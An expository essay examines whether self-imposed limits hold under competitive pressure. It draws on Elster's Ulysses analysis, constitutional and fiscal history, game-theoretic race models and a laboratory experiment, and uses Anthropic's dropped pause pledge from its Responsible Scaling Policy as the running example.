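# Whether Self-Binding Commitments Hold Under Competitive Pressure

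## What a self-binding commitment is, and how competition strains it

A self-binding commitment is a limit that an actor places on its own future conduct and intends to keep even if it later prefers otherwise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, promised to pause training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind them (Anthropic, 2023). It dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

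Governments and companies outside AI also make self-binding commitments. Legislatures write debt ceilings into constitutions, states renounce classes of weapons, and founders put restrictions into company charters. Those who make such commitments, in AI or elsewhere, give up room to expand, whether that means more troops, more borrowing, more capable models or a wider deployment scope (the range of users, uses and settings in which a developer allows its AI system to operate). Their rivals may keep expanding. Competitive pressure is the growing disadvantage of keeping a limit as rivals expand, and it is an open question whether self-imposed limits restrain anyone under that pressure.

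People who set a limit often try to protect it by entrenchment, which means making it harder to change than ordinary rules, for instance by requiring a supermajority or an outsider's consent. Anthropic's 2023 policy was mildly entrenched, since changes needed the board of directors' approval after consultation with a separate trust that helps govern the company. No law required the policy. A limit is legally binding only where a court or regulator can enforce it, and even then it may be slack, meaning set at or above what the actor would have done anyway, as when a statute caps a company at ten data centres but the company wants only six.

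### Ulysses at the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster built an account of self-binding on this story. Someone wholly ruled by desire would not think of this precaution, but Ulysses knows he is weak and uses the rope to do what a fully rational person could do by will alone.

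*Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) examines Elster's five conditions for an act to count as binding oneself. First, the actor must make a decision at one time, t1, in order to raise the probability of carrying out another decision at a later time, t2. A smoker who throws her cigarettes away so that she won't smoke later meets this condition, while one who forgets them at home does not. Second, if the act at t1 changes the options available at t2, it must remove at least one of the earlier options. Third, the act must set up some causal process in the outside world, because a private resolution still depends on the weak will that caused the problem. Fourth, binding oneself at t1 must meet less resistance than the right choice would have met at t2 without it. Fifth, the actor must bind herself by doing something, not by failing to act.

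Most political and corporate promises do badly on the second condition. Anthropic's published promise never removed its ability to go on training models. It could at most make that choice harder, through embarrassment, a board vote and unhappy staff. Elster's later work includes devices of this sort. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of his second book on the subject, lists the techniques people use: they remove options, attach penalties or delays to them, or keep themselves from knowing that the options exist. Nearly all the limits that states and companies adopt work through penalties and delays. How well they hold depends on how large the penalties are compared with the pressure to break the limits.

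The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has objected to the third condition. He argued that a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend has not set up a causal mechanism, because the arrangement depends on the friend's judgement at midnight, which the drinker does not control. Rothwell replies that this lack of control is the reason for handing over the keys. Both points apply to institutions. An enforcer who answers to the party being restrained gives little protection, but an independent one may interpret the commitment in a way its author did not expect.

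By 2000 Elster had changed his mind about constitutions. In 1979 he had suggested in passing that an electorate could use periodic elections to protect itself against its own impulsiveness. He now called this a mistake and remarked that "obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind". In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he credited the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he pointed out that Ulysses not only bound himself but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

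The correction reflects two separate doubts. The first is whether the people who make a constitution are binding themselves. A person may have a part that plans for the long term and can restrain the impulsive parts, but no group within a society has a built-in claim to speak for the general interest against the rest. When a majority at a constituent assembly entrenches a rule, it binds minorities, successors and opponents. The second doubt is whether constitutions bind at all. If framers forbid every amendment, the rule may do harm in circumstances they did not foresee, and later politicians may ignore it. If they allow amendment, the forbidden option remains available, so the rule may fail in the emergency it was written for.

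Rothwell thinks Elster conceded too much. On her account, he mistook the conditions of individual rationality for the conditions of commitment in general, and people can have commitments they never chose. She may be right about the concept, but Elster's correction is more useful for predicting behaviour because it draws attention to who bears the burden when a limit takes effect. Anthropic's 2023 policy is a mixed case. The company's leaders restricted themselves, but they also required contracts with distribution partners to hold those partners to the same or similar safety measures, and Anthropic (2026) later described the policy as a "forcing function" on a large and growing organisation. Leaders face much less strain in keeping a rule when they use it to discipline their staff than when it blocks something they want themselves.

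### Temptation, time inconsistency and competition

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because his preferences would change when the Sirens' song began and change back when it ended. Promises can also fail when preferences stay the same, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, is the classic demonstration. In its best-known example, unemployment is u = u\* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u\* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation that employers and workers expect, and λ is a positive number. A government that dislikes both inflation and unemployment does well to promise zero inflation. But if everyone believes the promise and sets wages accordingly, xᵉ is zero, and the government can bring unemployment below u\* by raising x slightly. Judged by its original preferences, it should now do so. Employers and workers anticipate this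 and raise xᵉ until the government would no longer gain from a further surprise. The country ends up with unemployment at u\* and inflation above zero, which is worse than the same unemployment with the promised zero inflation. This problem is called time inconsistency, because the plan that is best in advance stops being best once other people have acted on it. A government would therefore gain by giving up its discretion, if it could.

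The same structure appears whenever a promise brings benefits before it becomes hard to keep. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's hires joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice. He offers this as evidence that good conduct spreads through the industry, since competitors then copy the practice to win recruits. It also means that a developer gets part of the reward for a promise before the hard part of keeping it. The need to keep recruiting gives the developer some reason not to break the promise.

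Competition is different again, because it increases what a developer loses by keeping its commitment. Suppose a developer values what a six-month pause would achieve at 10, in whatever units it likes. While its rivals are two years behind, it would lose 4 by pausing, so it pauses. When they are three months behind, it would lose 15, so it does not. The developer still values what the pause would achieve at 10, and it has not given in to temptation.

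Making a commitment harder to break is a good remedy for temptation because the actor, like Ulysses before he heard the Sirens, judges the danger better when making the commitment than when tempted to break it. Under competition, an actor that had foreseen the competition it would face might well have made the same choice at the start as it did later. A stricter commitment then forces it to take a loss that it would not have accepted at either time. Outsiders may still want the commitment to hold if the limit protects them and someone else bears the loss, but whether it protects them depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that a developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, though it added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

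The usual answer to this problem is a conditional commitment, a promise that applies only if rivals do the same or lapses if they do not. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes some of these. In one, the company promises to delay a highly capable model for safety reasons as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Conditional promises are easier to keep, but they require the least in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest, unless rivals are also restraining themselves.

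Observers cannot easily tell temptation from competition, since an actor that has merely grown tired of its limit has good reason to blame its rivals. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, begins with a question he asks his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? In the story, Ulysses had told the crew beforehand to disregard anything he said within earshot of the Sirens. A company that revises its own policy gives its staff and the public no such instruction. The revision may reflect better information about the world or it may reflect temptation, and the board that approves it will cite better information in either case.

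### Five ways a limit gives way

Few actors under pressure announce that they are breaking their word. They have at least five routes out of a limit:

- Open breach: the actor exceeds the limit while the rule stands. France and Germany ran deficits above the euro area's ceiling of 3 per cent of GDP in 2003, and that November the finance ministers put the penalty procedure on hold.
- Amendment: the actor changes the rule. Anthropic replaced its pause promise by publishing a new version of the policy.
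- Reinterpretation: the actor widens what the limit permits without changing its text. In 2014 Japan's cabinet decided that the constitution's renunciation of war allowed the country to help defend an ally under attack.
- Circumvention: the actor keeps the letter of the limit and moves the activity to where the limit does not reach. American states with constitutional debt limits have set up public authorities that borrow outside them.
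- Quiet lapse: the actor stops doing what it promised and says nothing. Anthropic undertook in 2023 to define tests for its fourth tier of AI capability before it first trained a third-tier model; in February 2026, nine months after it had switched on third-tier safeguards, Anthropic described its higher tiers as "largely undefined".

The last example is disputable, as quiet lapses often are. Anthropic had switched on the third-tier safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that its models had passed the threshold, and it had revised the policy three times in between. A defender could argue that Anthropic never reached the point at which it had to keep the promise.

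Breach and amendment usually leave a date and a document. The other routes may leave neither, so a researcher who counts only formal repeals will overstate how well limits survive. Amendment is also hard to classify, because a change made through the proper procedure is not obviously a failure. Elster's dilemma about framers applies here, because a rule that nobody can ever revise will eventually forbid something sensible. The timing of the change and what it allowed are better evidence than the procedure. If the author of a limit loosens it just before it would have become a disadvantage, the limit has failed, even if the change was made properly.

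### Kept limits and effective limits

Whether an actor kept its limit is one question. Whether the limit changed what the actor did is another, and the answers can come apart in both directions. An effective limit makes the actor expand less than it would have done without it. Take a developer that promises in December to start no large training run for the next twelve months:

| | The limit changed what the developer did | The limit changed nothing |
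|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | It would have started in January, and it waits the full year. | It had no money for a run that year anyway. The limit is slack. |
| **Broken or dropped** | It would have started in January, and it holds out until June. | It would have started in January, and it does. |

The developer at the top right kept all its commitments without restraining anything, while the one at the bottom left broke its commitment but still delayed the run by five months. A scorecard of kept and broken promises would rank the first developer higher, even though the second did more to slow expansion.

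Anthropic's dropped policy shows how hard it can be to place a real case in the table. Anthropic says the old version did change its behaviour. To meet the third-tier standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers in order to block help with chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside reading of the new policy, notes that the company gave up the pause commitment without lowering any of its existing protections, so part of the old policy's effect outlasted the commitment. But this effect was on safeguards and is reported mostly by the company itself. It isn't evidence that the policy slowed the growth of Anthropic's models. Anthropic described the burden on its operations as reasonable, which suggests that the limit had not yet constrained the company much.

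Actors can also show restraint without such a promise. In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models. If the pledge had still been in force, many observers would have credited it with the delay. Measuring a limit's effect requires an estimate of how the same actor would have behaved without it. A comparison with actors that never adopted a limit is a poor substitute, because actors that choose limits differ from the others even before adopting them.

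## Theory: when an actor keeps a limit it could remove

An actor that sets a limit for itself can usually remove it later, so a theory of self-binding has to explain why the actor would keep the limit once it starts to hurt. The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *The State* (1985), doubted that it would. He compared a constitution to a chastity belt whose wearer keeps the key within reach. The belt may reassure an absent husband, as constitutional limits may reassure a government's subjects, but it can only cause delay. A constitution that nobody may lawfully amend is like a belt whose key the wearer has thrown away. De Jasay thought this would help little, because "there is always the locksmith", as he wrote in *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (2008), the lead essay of an online debate at Cato Unbound.

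### Who holds the key

De Jasay argues that politicians gain power by building a coalition and keep it by rewarding their supporters at other people's expense. A constitutional limit on taxing or spending restricts those rewards, and the coalition that wants the limit gone often has the votes to change it or to choose the people who interpret it.

Requiring a supermajority does not rescue the limit, in his view. In an interview quoted in Liberty Matters (2015), another online forum, he took the extreme case in which only two people stand in the way of a decision. Everyone else can offer the poorer of the two a share of the richer one's money in return for his vote. An outside enforcer seems a better hope. But as the economist Christopher Coyne explains in Liberty Matters, de Jasay saw a difficulty there as well. The usual case for having a state is that people break their agreements unless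 a third party enforces them. The state can do this for two merchants, but nobody stands above the state to do it for the state and its citizens. (A company does have a government above it, which makes its position different.)

The political scientist Michael Munger replied in *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (Cato Unbound, 2008) that rulers can have good reasons of their own to accept limits. A king who can override any limit cannot borrow cheaply, because lenders know he can also refuse to repay them. De Jasay answered in *The Possibility of Limited Government* (Cato Unbound, 2008) that true commitment is rare. He recalled that the economist Thomas Schelling had likened a constitution to a vow, which a person keeps only as long as he chooses to.

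De Jasay is right that a constitutional text has no force of its own, but people who can break its limits don't always want to. Some rules are self-enforcing, meaning that people with the power to break them prefer to keep them, given what others would do in response. In Liberty Matters, the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt gives the example of the rule of the road, where a driver who switches to the wrong side is among the first to suffer. Limits on expansion are harder to sustain, because an actor that breaks one usually gains at first. For such a limit to hold, the later consequences must be bad enough to outweigh that gain.

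### England after 1688

The best-known historical reply to doubts like de Jasay's is *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast. England's Stuart kings had extracted forced loans, sold monopolies and dismissed judges who ruled against them. In the revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the crown needed Parliament's regular consent to raise money and could no longer suspend laws alone. After 1701, it could not dismiss judges at will. Lenders became far more willing to finance the government, whose debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

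The arrangement required a separate body that controlled something the ruler repeatedly needed. That body also had to care about the limit, and Parliament did, because its members came from the propertied classes whose wealth earlier kings had seized. The threat behind the limit had to be believable too, and Parliament's side had removed two kings within forty years, beheading one of them. De Jasay could still ask what restrained Parliament, which now had the power to remove the limit. North and Weingast answered that Parliament contained many competing interests and shared power with the crown and the courts, so no single group could easily turn it against lenders.

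England was at war with France for most of the twenty-five years after 1688. This rivalry made the limit more valuable to the government, because a king who could not cheat his lenders could borrow more and pay for a larger army and navy. Because the limit constrained arbitrary seizure and helped the state expand, this case is poor evidence that a limit on expansion itself would survive a rival's growth.

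Later research also casts doubt on the link between the reforms and cheap credit. The economic historians Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution, and moved with wars and political turmoil. If lenders took that long to trust a constitutional limit, an actor that makes a promise of its own may not be rewarded for it quickly.

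### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Parliament could threaten the king because people were willing to act together against him. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast asked how people manage to act together in this way. In his model, a ruler needs the support of only one of two groups of citizens to stay in power. Suppose the ruler seizes property worth 3 from the first group. Each group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. The first group would give up 1 to recover 3 if it could count on the second. But the second group would lose 1 and recover nothing, so it doesn't resist, and the seizure succeeds.

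The unharmed group has a reason to help if it expects to be the next victim and to need the same help. Even then, both groups must agree on which acts call for resistance. People disagree about where a ruler's proper powers end, and a group that resists alone loses. A written constitution can solve this problem by marking a line that everyone can see. The line doesn't have to be anyone's ideal, as long as each group expects the other to act when the ruler crosses it.

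Weingast's example is England in the 1680s. Charles II drove the Whigs, one of the country's two political parties, out of local government, and the rival Tories went along with it. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the parties joined to remove him, then wrote down which royal acts both would treat as violations. The philosopher Gerald Gaus adds in *Our Moral Sense and the Extensive State* (Cato Unbound, 2008) that states respect a limit better when breaking it would offend most people's moral sense.

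A ruler can defeat this kind of resistance by sharing the proceeds with one group, as in de Jasay's bribe. Vague wording makes resistance even easier to defeat. Employees, investors and customers can all see when a company has broken a promise not to start any training run above a stated amount of computing power. If the company promises "adequate" safeguards, they first have to agree on what is adequate, and the company can dispute their answer.

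### How large a gain a limit can withstand

North and Weingast's lenders and Weingast's citizens both deter a breach by what they would do afterwards. The theory of repeated games gives this a simple form. Suppose that an actor gains g at once by breaking its limit, and then loses L in every later period because lenders, recruits or allies treat it worse. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the actor gives to the next period compared with the present one. The loss in the next period counts as dL today, the loss in the period after that as d²L, and so on. The total is

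dL + d²L + d³L + … = dL/(1 − d).

The actor keeps the limit if g is no larger than this total. With L = 1 and d = 0.9, the total is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the actor keeps the limit when g is 5 but removes it when g is 12. As rivals expand, g usually rises, and the limit fails once g passes 9.

The weight d depends on both an actor's patience and how likely it thinks the race is to end before later losses arrive. Suppose a developer would give the next period a weight of 0.96 if it were sure the race would continue. If it sees one chance in sixteen that the race will end first, d is 0.96 × 15/16 = 0.9. If it comes to see one chance in six, d is 0.96 × 5/6 = 0.8, and the threshold drops from 9 to 0.8/0.2 = 4. The gain of 5 is now enough for the developer to break the limit, though neither the gain nor the penalty has changed.

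Breaking the limit may help end the race. If a breach gives the developer an even chance of a lead so large that it no longer needs anyone's goodwill, the expected penalty with d = 0.9 is half of 9, or 4.5, so a gain of 5 is again enough to make the breach worthwhile. Threatening a developer's reputation is therefore least effective at holding it to a promise when it expects a decisive prize soon.

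*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) relies on penalties of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper proposes a broker who arranges deals in which AI developers share computing power and data, and who charges them a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress. Developers do not bypass the broker, because they would lose access to profitable deals later. This result assumes that direct deals are expensive to arrange and that sharing is worth much more than the fee. The scheme also has to start before AI capabilities advance too quickly, which fits the arithmetic above, because the threat of losing future deals is weak when little time is left to make them.

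The inequality means only that the penalties would be large enough if people imposed them. Lenders may forgive a defaulter who offers a higher rate, and recruits may join a company that broke its word if it has the best models. Outsiders may also fail to notice a breach. If they detect only one in three, the expected penalty falls from 9 to 3.

### The cheapest way out

Open breach, amendment, reinterpretation and the other routes out of a limit each have their own price. Let k be the cost that the actor pays at once for using a route, such as the effort of winning a supermajority or the legal fees of setting up a new entity. The actor keeps the limit if, for every available route,

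g ≤ k + dL/(1 − d).

Both k and L vary by route. Open breach may take no work but provoke a strong reaction. An amendment takes work, but people resent it less because the actor followed the rules. The following figures are invented to show the effect, with d = 0.9 throughout.

| Route | Immediate cost, k | Loss in each later period, L | Gain needed to make the route worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
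| Open breach | 0 | 1 | more than 9 |
| Amendment | 6 | 0.2 | more than 7.8 |
| Reinterpretation | 1 | 0.3 | more than 3.7 |

An actor that stands to gain 5 will reinterpret this limit rather than breach or amend it. Raising the penalty for amendment from 6 to 60 would not make the limit any stronger, because the actor would still reinterpret it. If breach, amendment and reinterpretation all deliver the same gain, the limit is only as strong as the lowest penalty among them. If reinterpretation would deliver only 3 of the 5, the limit survives.

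De Jasay expected politicians to find these routes. Econlib's *Can a Constitution Limit the State* describes his view that a coalition with enough power gets the change it wants, if only by reinterpreting the constitution. The inequality supports part of his argument by explaining why formal entrenchment so often disappoints. Drafters concentrate on the amendment procedure, and politicians who want change go around it. But the inequality also shows that he overreached, because whether an actor removes a limit it could remove depends on what it would gain, what it would lose and how much it values the future.

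### How rivals respond to restraint

So far g has been a given number, but in a race it depends on what rivals do, which may in turn depend on the limit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, argues that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, and that they might need to solve this problem together. Whether one company can improve matters alone depends on how the others react.

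Economists call actions strategic complements if an increase by one firm makes its rival want to increase too, and strategic substitutes if it makes the rival want to cut back. Suppose that you and your rival both develop AI at speed 4, and you slow to 2. If speeds are complements, the rival's best speed might be 2 plus half of yours, so it slows to 3. If they are substitutes, its best speed might be 6 minus half of yours, so it accelerates to 5. Your restraint lowers the combined speed from 8 to 5 in the first case but only to 7 in the second, where your rival also gains a much larger lead. When Anthropic claims that its example pulls rivals upward, it is in effect claiming that safety practices are complements.

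Complements make restraint more useful but not self-enforcing. If your best speed follows the same formula as your rival's, once your rival has slowed to 3 you would like to go at 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 rather than the 2 you promised. A rival that foresees this will not slow to 3. Your promise therefore changes its behaviour only if it believes you will stay at 2 when you would rather speed up.

### More firms, more speed

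*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a race of this sort. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, as reported by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well race and hope to win.

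A simplified example shows why two firms might race to build AGI even though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose the winner earns 100 unless there is a catastrophe, which would cost each firm 300. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if one firm builds AGI alone and 20 per cent if both race. A firm that stays out while its rival goes ahead expects to lose 0.15 × 300 = 45. If it joins, it has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = −20, a smaller loss than if it stays out. If neither firm raced, both would get 0, but either could then expect 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 300 = 40 by racing alone.

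The effect of restricting resources depends on the same cutoff. Giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but it raises the risk when the market is crowded. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with two or three developers and lower it in a market with many.

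Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to caution. If it convinces its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, probably because extra speed benefits them less when they are less afraid of being beaten. All of the firms can then end up better off. This is the most favourable theoretical result for self-binding, but commitment devices improve welfare in only some of the settings studied. The result also applies only once rivals believe the promise, and it doesn't explain why they would believe one that the firm can revise by a board vote. A single firm's caution would presumably also relieve less of the pressure on its rivals in a field of ten firms than in a field of two.

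### When restraint hands over the lead

In the two-firm example above, each firm could only race at full speed or stay out. Staying out raised a firm's expected loss from 20 to 45 but lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent, so outsiders might welcome a commitment that the firm itself would regret.

Many arguments for racing assume all-or-nothing choices of this kind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the standard case as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. It disputes this case, partly on the ground that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If it does, the two sides' decisions to race are strategic complements, which advocates of racing have overlooked.

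*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by treating the timing of deployment as an investment decision. Each actor can deploy AGI now or wait until it is more valuable and safer. Because the leader earns more than the follower, each deploys early to avoid coming second, even under some conditions where deployment has negative value for society. A higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of those conditions, because a catastrophe would hurt leader and follower alike and so gives neither a reason to prefer following. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, suggests that adding cumulative risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation. Shared danger makes an agreement more valuable to both sides, but it doesn't by itself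 make it safe to be the first to hold back.

Theoretical results also differ on the effect of more competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose risky activity destroys them all if it passes an unknown threshold. All of them choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. Adding players reduces recklessness, the opposite of the result in Polborn's 2026 joint paper. Since Polborn helped produce both results, the difference probably reflects how the models describe the danger, and the number of firms alone is a poor basis for policy.

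Firms may show restraint even without a commitment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait so that a rival takes the risks and they can learn from its experience. An outsider might wrongly attribute such a firm's delay to its safety policy.

When one competitor is behind, the two sides can make a bargain instead of relying on a promise. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact is self-enforcing because each side would lose by ending it. But when being first is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the competitors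 is neither too small nor too large. A leader with a narrow lead may therefore be unable to get such a pact, even though it has the most reason to want one.

### Promises backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and penalties to a model of a race between two teams. In each round, a team chooses to work safely or unsafely. Working safely lowers its payoff and moves it one step forward. Working unsafely doesn't lower its payoff and moves it s = 1.5 steps. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A winner that ignored safety loses everything with probability r.

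The prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter, which makes the dilemma easy to derive. Count the prize per round, taking a safe team's pace as the standard. Two safe teams get 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast and expect (1 − r)s/2 each. The teams therefore do better together by being safe when r is above 1 − 1/s, or one third. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, with an expected value of (1 − r)s, and leaves the safe team nothing. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent, safety pays better only when

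1/2 + 0 > (1 − r)(s + s/2),

which requires r to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78. Between one third and 0.78, teams that copy whatever earns most will drift into unsafe work, though they would all earn more by being safe.

Han and colleagues then let the teams promise to be safe before the race. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If a team then breaks the promise, its opponent or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A team that refuses to promise may work unsafely without penalty. When a team can slow a cheating opponent by 1 while slowing itself by only 0.3, the strategy of promising, keeping the promise and punishing cheats spreads at risks in the lower part of the dilemma range. At higher risks, most teams work safely without promising. At risks below one third, most refuse to promise and take the risk, which serves the teams best in this model.

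Promising works here because teams willing to promise safety still work unsafely against anyone who refuses, so an opponent cannot exploit their caution by refusing. The sanction matters just as much, because some teams make the promise and break it when punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat. This is a serious problem for competitors who have to police each other, since a developer that stops to punish a rival slows its own progress. An institution outside the race does not have this problem and produces similar results in the model, though halving its penalty weakens those results in the dilemma range.

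The model assumes that someone can detect a breach and slow the offender down, which is the main difficulty in practice. It also assumes that only the team taking a risk bears it, so the finding that unsafe work is sometimes best would not carry over to a technology that could harm people outside the race. Han and colleagues note from earlier work that the range in which safety prevails without any promise disappears when there are more than two teams.

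### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a version of this race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

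Choosing Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, and choosing Unsafe by 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had moved furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied took 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

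These rules reward a tiny lead. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one instead chooses Unsafe once, she wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, her risk is only 10 per cent, and she can expect to earn about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60 per cent, choosing Unsafe in about 56 per cent of later rounds in both groups. The figure was 64 per cent in a group with a maximum of 10 per cent, which the researchers added afterwards. Players' taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

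The clearest pattern was in how players reacted to each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This is consistent with speeds being strategic complements, as in the model where one firm's caution slows the others. It doesn't prove that they are, because each move in a race depends on everything that came before.

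The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one full statistical model (p = 0.048) and by about a quarter in another (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

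Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without one. Participants also had no way to make a promise, and Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment and monitoring among the features that later studies should add. The players were anonymous, had no reputation to lose and competed for a couple of pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A company does have a reputation, because its rivals, staff and customers remember what it did last year. A participant could switch from Safe to Unsafe with one click, but a company's managers have to persuade a board or a safety team before they abandon a limit.

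## Why limits that actors choose for themselves are hard to evaluate

In their laboratory race, Fernández Domingos and Han set the size of the risk each group of players faced. States and companies, however, choose their own limits, and those that adopt them usually already differ from those that don't. This selection problem distorts any simple comparison between adopters and non-adopters.

### How selection distorts a comparison

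When researchers compare actors that have adopted a limit with actors that have not, the gap they observe is a sum:

observed gap = effect of the limit on its adopters + difference there would have been without it.

Suppose that, without a limit, 50 cautious actors would grow by 2 per cent a year and 50 expansive ones by 6 per cent. Adopting the limit lowers an actor's growth by 1 percentage point. If 40 cautious and 10 expansive actors adopt it, the adopters grow on average by (40 × 1 + 10 × 5)/50 = 1.8 per cent and the rest by (10 × 2 + 40 × 6)/50 = 5.2 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for 10 cautious and 40 expansive adopters.

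| Adopters | Adopters' growth | Others' growth | Observed gap | Gap without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cautious, 10 expansive | 1.8% | 5.2% | −3.4 points | −2.4 points |
| 10 cautious, 40 expansive | 4.2% | 2.8% | +1.4 points | +2.4 points |

When mostly cautious actors adopt the limit, it looks more than three times as effective as it is, and it would seem to cut growth by 2.4 points even if it did nothing. When mostly expansive actors adopt it, perhaps because their lenders insist, it seems to raise growth. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein compares the problem to testing a drug by letting sick and healthy people decide whether to take it. If mostly sick people take it, its users may be in worse health than everyone else even though the drug works.

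Researchers could measure a limit's true effect by comparing adopters with equally cautious non-adopters. If cautious adopters grow by 1 per cent and cautious non-adopters by 2 per cent, the limit reduces growth by 1 percentage point. But researchers can rarely observe caution directly.

Both errors appear in research on the limits that American states place on taxes and spending. Krol (1997), in *A Survey of the Impact of Budget Rules on State Taxation*, describes a study by Kim Rueben in which such limits seemed to raise spending until she corrected for selection, after which they lowered it by 1.8 per cent. Law & Liberty's *State Spending With Limits, and Without* reports that in a study by Benjamin Zycher, the small restraining effect found in earlier work disappeared after a similar correction. Primo (2016), in *State Constitutions and Fiscal Policy*, lists how studies handle selection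 among the reasons their findings on fiscal rules conflict.

### Easy promises and high compliance

Scholars of international treaties have argued about selection for decades. By the early 1990s several, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had concluded that states keep most of their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. They inferred that persuasion and technical help matter more than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but did not think it supported that inference.

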